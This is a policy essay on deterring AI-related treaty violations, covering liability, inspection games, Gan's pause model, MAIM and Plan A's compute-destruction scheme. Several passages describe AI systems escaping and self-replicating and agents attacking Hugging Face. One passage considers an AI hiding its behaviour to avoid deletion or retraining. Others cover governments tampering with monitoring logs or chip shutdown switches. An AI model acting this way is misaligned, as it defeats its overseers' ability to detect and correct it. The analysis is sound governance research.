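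The injured country may also lack the will to punish a violation. Iklé doubted that outrage would last, because public memory is short. The country might not want to endanger its long-term plans over a violation that has already succeeded. Iklé also expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. To deter violations, he thought, a country must visibly accept higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. A government that has just lost an AI race to a cheat might find both hard to promise, although resuming the race could be part of the punishment.

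Brad Roberts found that punishing violators had in some ways become more complicated by 2001. When many countries belong to a treaty, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the NPT, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq. Allies also doubted American evidence after unproven accusations, such as the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. But Roberts still saw some use in sanctions. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator with North Korea in the 1990s, credited them with an important part in getting the decisions Washington wanted from the North Korean government.

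An escaped AI system might threaten every country, which would give them all a reason to act, but a government's secret training run would mainly threaten its rivals, and its allies might prefer to argue about the evidence rather than act.

### When the harm exceeds what the violator can lose

A penalty can't take more than the violator has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 therefore treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would create a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it would never have to pay for most of it.

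The company takes on risky projects that it should avoid, and it takes too little care with the ones it runs. In Shavell's model, an injurer who must pay for any accident takes more care the more assets it has, and takes none if it has very little to lose. A start-up with a few months' money left may therefore be more reckless than a rich competitor under the same law. Shavell (2005) found the same two problems in a later model of people whose assets are less than the harm they might cause.

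Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its AI system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. Safeguards that halve that chance would reduce the expected damage by $100 billion a year, so society would benefit from them at any cost below that. But the company can lose only $1 trillion. Under strict liability, which makes it pay whether or not it was careless, the safeguards would save it an expected $10 billion a year. If they cost $15 billion a year, it won't install them.

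A negligence rule works better here. If the court excuses a company that had the required safeguards, installing them removes its entire expected liability of $20 billion, so the company will pay $15 billion for them. It still won't pay $50 billion, even though safeguards at that price would also be worthwhile for society. The court also has to know which safeguards to require, and AI experts haven't agreed on that.

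Shavell considered several remedies. The law could require companies to buy insurance, so that the premium reflects the whole expected harm. Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can check how careful it is, and might otherwise make it less careful. No insurer could pay $10 trillion either. Requiring a minimum level of assets would exclude the most reckless start-ups, but even the richest company couldn't pay for the worst harms. Criminal penalties can affect managers who have little money at stake. Safety regulation takes effect before the accident, so it doesn't depend on what the company can pay, but the regulator has to know what to require.

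His model also assumes that a court will still exist after the accident to collect the money, which is reasonable for a chemical plant. If a company's managers think that a catastrophe would destroy the courts as well, the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason to avoid it. The prospect of their own deaths may not deter them enough either, because a manager who bears one eight-billionth of the harm of human extinction, and receives a large share of the profits, may still take a risk that almost everyone else would reject.

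### Five kinds of violator

The conditions for deterrence hold to different degrees for the people, organisations and systems that might cross a line.

| Violator | Deliberate choice | Likely attribution | Punisher with means and will | Penalty the violator can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes | Fair for a large training run, poor for a secret theft | Doubtful against a great power | Yes |
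| Company | Usually | Good where officials can demand records | Usually, in its home country | Yes, up to its value and its managers' freedom |
| Thief | Yes | Better for an employee than for an outsider | Only if police can make an arrest | Yes, mainly prison |
| Negligent operator | Chooses how much care to take, not the crossing | Good if the records survive | Usually, unless the harm is catastrophic | Yes, up to its assets |
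| AI system acting on its own | Unclear | Possible for the model, harder for each copy | People may be unable to reach every copy | None that anyone has shown to work |

A state has more to lose than any other violator. Other states can cut off its chips and trade or strengthen the alliances against it. But the United States, Russia and China can veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, so their rivals would have to organise the punishment outside the UN. If a government expects an illegal AI model to give it a decisive military advantage, it may also expect the model to protect it from punishment. Its rivals would then need forces that the model could not disable, much as Wohlstetter argued that nuclear deterrence requires forces that can survive a first strike. They would also have to convince the government of this beforehand. They might prefer to make the breach fail by sabotaging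 the project before it was finished.

Companies are the easiest to punish where courts work and officials can demand documents. But a company that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world economy stands to gain so much that it may regard even a very large fine as a cost of business. Managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine. A company that its government considers essential to national security will also know that the government may hesitate to ruin it.

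The threat of punishment is stronger for some thieves than for others. The police can easily find an employee who copies a model's weights, and she has a salary to lose. An offer of $5 million for the file may not persuade her to accept a good chance of ten years in prison. A hacker who works for a foreign state risks much less. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. If anything deters the state that employs such a hacker, it is a threat against the state itself, which requires attribution good enough to justify a dispute between governments.

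A negligent operator loses control of an AI system without deciding to, so a threat to punish the loss can work only by making the operator more cautious beforehand. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI staff received alerts about their agents, investigated them and let the tests continue. How much more cautious a threat to punish the attack could have made them depends on how likely they thought an attack was. Overconfidence therefore weakens the threat when a careless operator most needs it. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent and the operator believes it is 0.01 per cent, the penalty has only a hundredth of its proper effect.

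An AI system has no money to lose and can't serve a prison sentence. Its developer could threaten to delete or retrain it, and a system that acted to preserve itself or its goals might conceivably respond to that. But a system with copies elsewhere would lose little if one were deleted. The threat would also give the system a reason to hide its behaviour, which would lengthen detection time. Relying on such a threat would be unjustified without much better evidence of how these systems make decisions.

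When someone who causes harm can't pay for it, the law can hold another party liable. Employers are often liable for their employees, and parents sometimes for their children. Shavell notes that this reduces risk to the extent that the liable party has assets and can control the behaviour. A developer has both assets and control while the AI system runs on the developer's machines. If the system escapes or is stolen, the developer may still have the assets but no longer has control, so liability can influence only what the developer does before then.

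### Which crossings punishment could deter

The clearest counterexample to the OECD essay's claim is the deliberate publication of a dangerous model's weights. Publication may become irreversible within days, but a company that publishes openly is easy to identify and can still be punished afterwards. If the law banned such publication and threatened managers with prison, most companies would probably comply. The same law would do much less to prevent an anonymous upload, which is just as irreversible.

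Punishment could probably deter many companies from a forbidden training run if officials had a good chance of discovering it and the penalty fell on individuals as well as shareholders. It might deter a smaller state that depends on foreign chips and trade. It is much less likely to deter a great power that expects a decisive advantage or fears that a rival is about to gain one.

The threat of prison helps deter employees from theft, but it does little to deter foreign hackers whose own government protects them. A state might refrain from a theft if it expected others to trace it, but it has little reason to expect this because so many intrusions go undiscovered for years. Similarly, a criminal who orders an AI system to copy itself across the internet acts deliberately and would dislike prison, but investigators may not be able to connect him with the copies.

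The essay is right that no known penalty would stop an AI system from replicating on its own. It is partly right about accidental escapes. The threat of punishment would make some developers more careful, but it would least affect those who were sure that nothing could go wrong or had little left to lose. An inspector who found a missing safeguard could penalise such a developer before anything escaped, without having to prove that a disaster was likely.

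## How much monitoring deters when a response is still possible

When a violator keeps the gain from a breach, only a penalty can make the breach unprofitable. If other governments can respond in time, they can also take away the gain, so a smaller chance of detection may be enough to deter. Mathematicians have tried to calculate that chance since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspections.

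### Inspection games

An inspection game models an inspector with limited resources and another party who will break a rule if they expect to gain from it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket whenever the chance of a check is above 5 per cent. The transport company doesn't need to stop every fare-dodger. In Avenhaus's solution, some passengers still travel without a ticket, and their fines just cover the cost of the inspectors.

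An arms control treaty aims for full compliance. Avenhaus's condition for this amounts to the one already given for a violator who loses the gain when caught, p × S > (1 − p) × G, where S is the penalty and G the gain. In other words, a state will comply if its chance of escaping detection is below

S / (S + G).

False alarms make full compliance harder to achieve, but Avenhaus showed that inspectors can restore it by credibly announcing their testing standard in advance.

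*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses in full another game, in which a state's gain from a violation grows with the time before detection. A thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation. If that is the only inspection, the penalty must exceed a whole year's gain to deter a violation. One reliable extra visit halfway through the year cuts the necessary penalty to half a year's gain. If the state can't tell whether the extra visit has already happened, about 37 per cent of a year's gain is enough, because the state can't wait for the inspectors to leave before starting a violation.

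This suits harm that builds up gradually. Other games have a critical time, after which detection is too late to count. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats them as a separate class. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) uses a critical time for sites that store many identical items. The response window (w) is also a critical time.

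### A pause between a leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea of a critical time to AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause frontier AI if either could secretly carry on. He wants to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes a five-year pause by the United States and China. The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output himself.

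In the model, one country (the leader) is six months ahead of the other (the follower). The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. During the pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, the leader doesn't know at first and keeps pausing. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that a follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to draw level, which is its catch-up time.

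The catch-up time is twice the lead because the follower has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. Suppose the gap is 29 units of capability, the follower's own research covers one unit a month, and diffusion closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower moves at almost five units a month, a pace that would close the gap in about six months. But it slows to 2.3 units a month by the time ten units remain, so closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

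In the model, the leader restarts its own development when it learns of the breach, and both countries return to the race they would have had without an agreement. The time to irreversible harm (H) is the catch-up time, the response time (L) is the time the leader needs to restart, and the window is H minus L. Gan's main example assumes an immediate restart, so the window is the full catch-up time of 12 months. This is optimistic because it leaves no time for governments to check the evidence or argue about it. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public.

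The model also assumes that being overtaken is irreversible. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated undetected from the first day would overtake the leader. But the leader would restart when the pause ended at month 36 and still be first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to achieve something lasting, such as a successful attack.

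### The detection rate that deters

Gan gives each country a value for each possible outcome.

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | – | 0.6 |

Gan values each outcome by adding the worth of survival (1) to that of control over what follows (4, or 2 if the countries share it), multiplying the sum by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys both, and subtracting a penalty for development or delay. Gan assumes a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Keeping the pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan acknowledges that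 no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

Suppose monitors would discover a continuing violation at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they discover nothing for w months is e^(−mw), so they catch the cheat within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who escapes gets T, and one who gets caught falls back to R. On average, cheating is worth

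T × e^(−mw) + R × (1 − e^(−mw)).

Complying is worth C. Both countries pay for the monitoring either way, so its cost doesn't affect the choice. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) / (T − R),

which means that

m ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w.

With Gan's values, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. Dividing by 12 months gives 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation, and would have only a 32 per cent chance of doing so within the window.

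This little monitoring is enough because a cheat risks losing 1.5 (C − R) to gain 0.7 (T − C). Avenhaus's formula gives the same answer, since 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.7) is 68 per cent. Gan adds a link between that probability and the window. If the window is half as long, the monitors have to be twice as good to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time.

The result also depends on the assumption that a follower caught cheating loses all its gains when the leader restarts. A follower caught in the eleventh month has almost caught up with the leader and keeps what it has learned, but the model assigns it the same value as one caught in the first month. If that value were 1.5 instead of 1.0, deterring a follower from cheating would require a 41 per cent chance of detection.

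### Deterring a cheat and stopping one

At a 32 per cent chance of detection, a government that calculates as Gan assumes has nothing to gain by cheating, but one that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Undetected cheating hardly matters for bus tickets, because each unpaid fare costs the company a few euros. If a secret advance is irreversible, one success defeats the agreement, so the agreement depends on deterring every attempt.

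A government might cheat because it values control more than its rival supposes. If a successful advance were worth 4.0 to it instead of 3.2, cheating at this level of monitoring would be worth about 3.0, more than the 2.5 from complying. It may also be overconfident about its ability to hide the work, or a laboratory may carry on without telling the government. If the chance that someone tries is 10 per cent, the chance of a successful breakout is nearly 7 per cent.

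To limit a cheat's chance of success to some tolerated level β, the monitors need

m ≥ ln(1 / β) / w.

The table applies this to a 12-month window.

| Tolerated chance of success | Findings a month | Average time to a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (just enough to deter) | 0.032 | 31 months |
| 50% | 0.058 | 17 months |
| 10% | 0.19 | 5 months |
| 1% | 0.38 | 2.6 months |

Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone. In Gan's example, the two countries would refuse that much. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 times m, the monthly rate of findings, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Even with monitoring at that rate from the first day, a cheat would still succeed about 51 per cent of the time. The countries would accept enough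 monitoring to reduce that to 10 per cent only if it cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

The cost is as arbitrary as the other values, so real governments might be able to afford the stricter standard. But an agreement can meet the usual test for deterrence and still give a determined cheat a more than even chance of succeeding. Negotiators who fear an irreversible result should therefore decide what chance of successful cheating they can tolerate, as well as consider whether cheating would benefit the cheat on average.

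### A window that shrinks during the pause

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and that their compute doubles every six months. Neither uses the added compute to build more capable models, so the capability gap between them stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Window | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
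|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement needs a window of at least 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.056), and the window is shorter than that after month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that date, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

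A treaty that set one detection standard for the whole pause could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it required monitors to discover any violation within a year, which seems adequate at the start of the pause. If the follower started cheating in month 12 and monitors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out.

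The month 18.9 figure depends heavily on the assumptions and is not a forecast. If the leader needs two months to restart, the last date is month 10.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. Halving it keeps the agreement going until at least month 31.8, after which the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that started cheating could catch up. Gan also considers a treaty that requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verifies that they do. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5.

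A treaty could also limit the growth in compute. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes setting the limits of a pause by how long a violator would need to reach dangerous capabilities. It recommends a breakout time of two to three years, and tighter limits on chips or permitted models whenever a leaked research advance shortens it. The target is long because estimates could be wrong. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, there would still be time to react, but an estimated one year might turn out to be four months. In Gan's model, too, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Governments would then have to verify a limit on chips as well as a halt in research.

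### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The follower in the main example is weak. Its own research achieves only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would, and it relies on diffusion for 81 per cent of its initial progress. A real rival in a mutual pause would probably be stronger, which would shorten the window.

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind and learning nothing from the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could never agree to a pause on these terms, because an agreement requires a catch-up time of 6.89 months. They could at least start a pause if monitoring cost half as much.

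If the countries are equally capable, a country that cheats moves ahead on the first day because it has no gap to close. In Gan's example, an agreement is never possible if a decisive lead is six months of full-speed progress. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

In the main example, each country expects half of the control after a race. Unequal expected shares can shorten or lengthen the agreement. If the leader expects 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it lasts only until month 2.9. If the leader expects 45 per cent, the follower has less reason to cheat, and the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

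### When the race is too dangerous to restart

All these results depend on the leader restarting when it discovers a breach. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But the example assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, and in Gan's own simulation the risk is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, racing would be worth 0.2 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = −0.2 to the leader, while waiting would be worth at least 0. The leader would rather let the follower win than join a race that would probably destroy both countries. If the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring will deter it.

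Governments face a similar problem when they threaten nuclear retaliation, except that here the threat is weakest when there is most reason to agree to a pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so with the simulated risks the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Nothing in the model deters cheating before then. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

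A much safer race doesn't solve the problem either. When Gan lowers the simulated risk of a race to 28 per cent, the leader would restart immediately, but both countries gain less from avoiding the race. At the assumed cost of monitoring, they would stop paying for it after month 0.1.

After a finding, the leader in the game can only restart or wait. A government might also be able to impose sanctions or disable the follower's computers, and it could threaten to do so even if it would never restart the race. Repeated agreements might also help deter cheating, because a country that cheats would lose the benefit of later ones. Gan's game covers a single round of decisions, so it leaves out this effect.

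The game also leaves out false alarms, which would be harmful if the response is to restart a dangerous race. If monitors had a 1 per cent chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false report during a three-year pause would be about 30 per cent. Governments would want to check each report before acting, which would use up part of the window for responding.

### Monitoring that exposes too much

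Gan counts the cost of monitoring as money and other resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections also create a security risk, which has prevented many more agreements than expense has. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to defeat it.

Without that problem, their model predicts that rivals could always agree to limit their weapons, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower state would learn of a breach at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement. It would be no worse off for having signed, and both states would save the cost of an arms race until a breach. On this view, a short response window doesn't by itself rule out an agreement if monitoring is good enough.

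Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest why states so rarely accept such monitoring. After the Gulf War, the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, who lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, although it no longer had the weapons they were looking for.

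Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at home.

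AI may be a hard case by these standards. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst where the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and where it shares a site with other secrets. A large data centre is easy to see, but from outside, a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one. An inspector who examined the code closely enough to tell them apart might learn the laboratory's best methods or find a way to steal the weights. Military or intelligence software might also run in the same building.

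Even a moderate loss of security could greatly shorten the agreement in Gan's example. If each country values the secrets it would expose at 0.5, whether or not anyone cheats, the most monitoring it would accept falls from 0.056 to 0.037 findings a month. The agreement then ends just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without seeing the secrets. The INF Treaty became possible after American negotiators limited the most intrusive inspections to one factory and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A third party could also inspect a site and report only whether the state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to be competent and impartial. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states which expected their rivals to deceive them sometimes accept intensive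 verification, despite its risks, when a new leader or social unrest makes the other side's behaviour harder to predict.

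## Threats to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds

In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival cheating can only restart its own programme or wait. A real government might instead disable the rival's project before it succeeds, as Israel did in 2007 when it bombed Syria's nearly finished reactor. A government that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to start a forbidden one, because it would probably spend the money and gain nothing.

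Threatening to disable a rival's AI project is deterrence by denial, and it avoids some weaknesses of punishment. It doesn't require anyone to punish a government that an advanced AI may already have made too powerful to punish, and the attacker needs to know only where the computers are, not who ordered the project. But unlike a fine, which a court can impose years after a breach, sabotage has to take effect before the project succeeds, so detection time (D) plus response time (L) must be less than the time to irreversible harm (H). Mistaken sabotage is also harder to correct than a mistaken fine, which a court can refund, because an attack on another country's data centre could start a war.

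### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a country might dominate all others if it alone controlled a superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, and might endanger everyone if it lost control of one. They expected a rival that foresaw either outcome to act before it happened.

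States would sabotage a rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, but ordinary commercial use is not supposed to provoke sabotage. The possible measures range from spying and secret cyberattacks to open attacks, including missile strikes on data centres. No treaty has to define the forbidden act, so each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat can be stable because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. If the United States and China can each disable the other's project, neither can count on winning by suddenly racing ahead. The threat is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, since a government that carries it out may save itself from domination. They expect this situation to arise without an agreement, but they want governments to maintain it by making clear in advance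 how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

Under MAIM, D depends on spies and L on preparation. Hackers who already have access to a data centre's power supply might act within hours, while a team starting from nothing could need months. Suppose a bid for superintelligence takes eight months, spies need five to discover it, and their government needs one more to decide and attack. The sabotage succeeds with two months to spare. If AI systems speed up the research so that the bid takes four months, the spies discover it a month after it has succeeded.

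A successful attack may also do no more than delay the project. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. A cyberattack that delays a rival by three months adds three months to H, which is useful if the attacker has a plan for that time. But the rival will then hide and protect its project better, so D and L will probably be longer next time.

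### Arnold's observability problem

A government can sabotage a bid for superintelligence only if it can recognise one. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard this is. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data, which satellites cannot photograph. Arnold's example is the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington.

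R1 is only moderately good evidence for his point. American officials misjudged how cheaply a Chinese company could build a good model. Missing a project close to superintelligence would be a bigger mistake, and such a project might still need huge data centres. But the case shows that a government can watch a rival's chips closely and still misjudge its progress.

Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, possibly too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, and to take place in many laboratories at once. More spying would help, but an agent who learns enough about a laboratory to judge its progress can also steal its methods, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced than they are.

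Poor information can cause two kinds of mistakes. If American spies miss a powerful new model design in China, the United States doesn't respond and China may reach superintelligence first. If they see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, the United States may attack a harmless project.

### Striking on a false alarm

How sure a government needs to be before it attacks depends on what it fears. Suppose it puts the cost of a strike at K, including the risk of retaliation, and the harm from letting a real bid succeed at B. If q is the probability that the alarm is true, striking seems better than waiting when

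q × B > K,

or when q is greater than K / B. With K at 10 and B at 100, the government would strike on any alarm that it thought more than 10 per cent likely to be true. Close to that threshold, about nine in ten strikes would hit a project that was no threat.

Fear of permanent domination makes B very large, which makes MAIM believable but also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Sabotage with a small downside has the same problem. If a secret cyberattack has a downside of only 1, the same government would use it at a probability of 1 per cent, and half the large training runs in the other country might meet that threshold. Each attack would do less damage than a missile, but the victim could not be sure that a missile wouldn't come next.

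A government can reduce the danger by waiting for better evidence if the response window is long enough, but waiting looks reckless if H may be only weeks away. Arnold describes how this could become a spiral in which each side fears that its rival suspects it of nearing superintelligence and is about to attack, so each has a reason to attack first. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states learn to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, but Arnold doubts that the United States or China could do so both accurately and quickly. The 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests that his doubt is reasonable, since governments had months to examine the evidence and still got it wrong.

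### Plan A's compute destruction scheme

An agreement could give rivals better information and settle in advance how they may disable each other's computers. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. Companies must publish their research. The world keeps building chips, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

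The extra chips would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because countries could then race much faster than they could before signing. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which lets each country destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement began. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explained two ways to do this in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

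Kokotajlo proposes that each country build its new data centres where the rival can reach them. The United States would put its centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its centres in Canada, although he would accept other host countries. If the agreement broke down, each country could seize the other's sites. He presumes that the staff would destroy the chips before they could be captured. Seizing these sites would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres just outside Washington.

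The other way is to design chips that run only while they receive a code from the rival country. If China stopped sending the code, the American chips would stop. Plan A uses both methods because some politicians may distrust an electronic switch that somebody could hack, and others may refuse to put their country's data centres abroad.

In the blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi calls Plan A a version of MAIM. The main difference is that Plan A's governments would agree by treaty to make themselves vulnerable, whereas under MAIM, saboteurs have to find their own access. This should make L much shorter. D should be shorter too, because rivals could watch the research as it happened.

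Kokotajlo presents the scheme as a way to make progress reversible. If the agreement failed, destroying the new data centres would return both countries to roughly the computing capacity they had before it. But they would keep the published algorithms, the engineers' experience and any copies of model weights stored elsewhere, as Iran kept its knowledge when it lost its centrifuges. Neither method would reach hidden chips, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates might be 1.5 per cent of existing chips.

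### How quickly a later breakout could succeed

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks Plan A could make an intelligence explosion much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulated chips to dry wood that people pile up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

Davidson's estimate uses the AI Futures Project's figures. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, making it roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033. Another year of fivefold growth, followed by six years at about 1.6-fold, multiplies it by another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so a breakout in 2033 would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A breakout in 2040, after four tenfold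 steps, would go 5^4 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to about 600.

The factor of five matters most, and it is hard to test because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. For an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030, the table shows how long it would take under this assumption and two lower ones.

| Speed-up from ten times as much compute | In 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
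| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (Davidson's assumption) | 15 days | 14 hours |

The calculation also uses the whole world's compute, which no single country would have. Davidson notes that the American share falls from 80 to 35 per cent in the scenario. American compute would then grow about 4,400-fold by 2040, and an American breakout would be about 350 times faster instead of 600, which would still take only about a day. Banned algorithms could shorten the time further, since every company would have read about them and a cheat could start using them at once.

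These times are rough estimates of H. With 15 days, governments could perhaps take three days to detect a breakout, five to agree on what it was and two to act. With 14 hours, they would barely have time to reach the right people. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an unrestrained race would almost certainly cause human extinction, a faster race later can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

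### Noticing a breakout

Davidson thinks that even a few days' delay in detection could make the threat fail. The intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might copy its weights and best methods to a safe place just before losing its data centres, which would put it well ahead in any later race. A government planning to cheat would first attack the monitoring equipment, and it might have millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, but this would be awkward because people strengthening the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

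Kokotajlo proposes total transparency. Frontier research centres would publish their activity logs in real time for rival companies, foreign governments and academics to read. Monthly visits from auditors, he argues, would give a company a month to cheat. Auditors might also fail to recognise dangerous research disguised as safety work, whereas a competitor has the expertise and motive to expose it.

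This would probably detect a reckless company quickly. It is less likely to catch a government that has tampered with the logs, the case that worries Davidson. Data centres that serve customers would also stay private, so monitors would need another way to check that nobody was doing research in them. If a government cut off its logs, rivals would notice at once, but they would have to work out whether it was cheating or had a technical fault.

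### Resistance at the data centres

The violator could also defend its computers by secretly disabling the chips' shutdown mechanism, disrupting the rival's armed forces and flying in troops to hold the sites. As a partial remedy, Davidson proposes banning a country's military from the area around its own data centres and from anywhere near the country that hosts them.

Kokotajlo's assumption that staff would wreck their own chips is also doubtful in this situation. If they need only ten more hours to reach superintelligence, they have a strong reason to keep the machines running until the last moment. The assumption makes sense if they have nothing to gain by holding out.

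A third strong AI power would complicate the scheme further. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China only the rest, the United States could not stop a European breakout without China's help, and China might be working with Europe. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who may destroy what, and thinks it very plausible that the parties would not agree on a good deal.

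### The decision to destroy

Davidson worries most that leaders would have the means to destroy the data centres but decide not to. Fear of retaliation deters the United States from launching a nuclear attack on Russia, but under Plan A the same fear would discourage enforcement. If the United States broke the agreement, China would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones, which would protect the United States from punishment.

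China might also end up further behind if both countries lost their new data centres. Each would keep a reserve of older compute that its rival couldn't reach, proportional to the compute it had before the agreement. Davidson calculates that by 2040 China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after those losses.

Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because the violator could rebuild them. The chip factories and the robots that build factories would have to be destroyed too, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips. A president about to destroy most of the economy would face far greater pressure.

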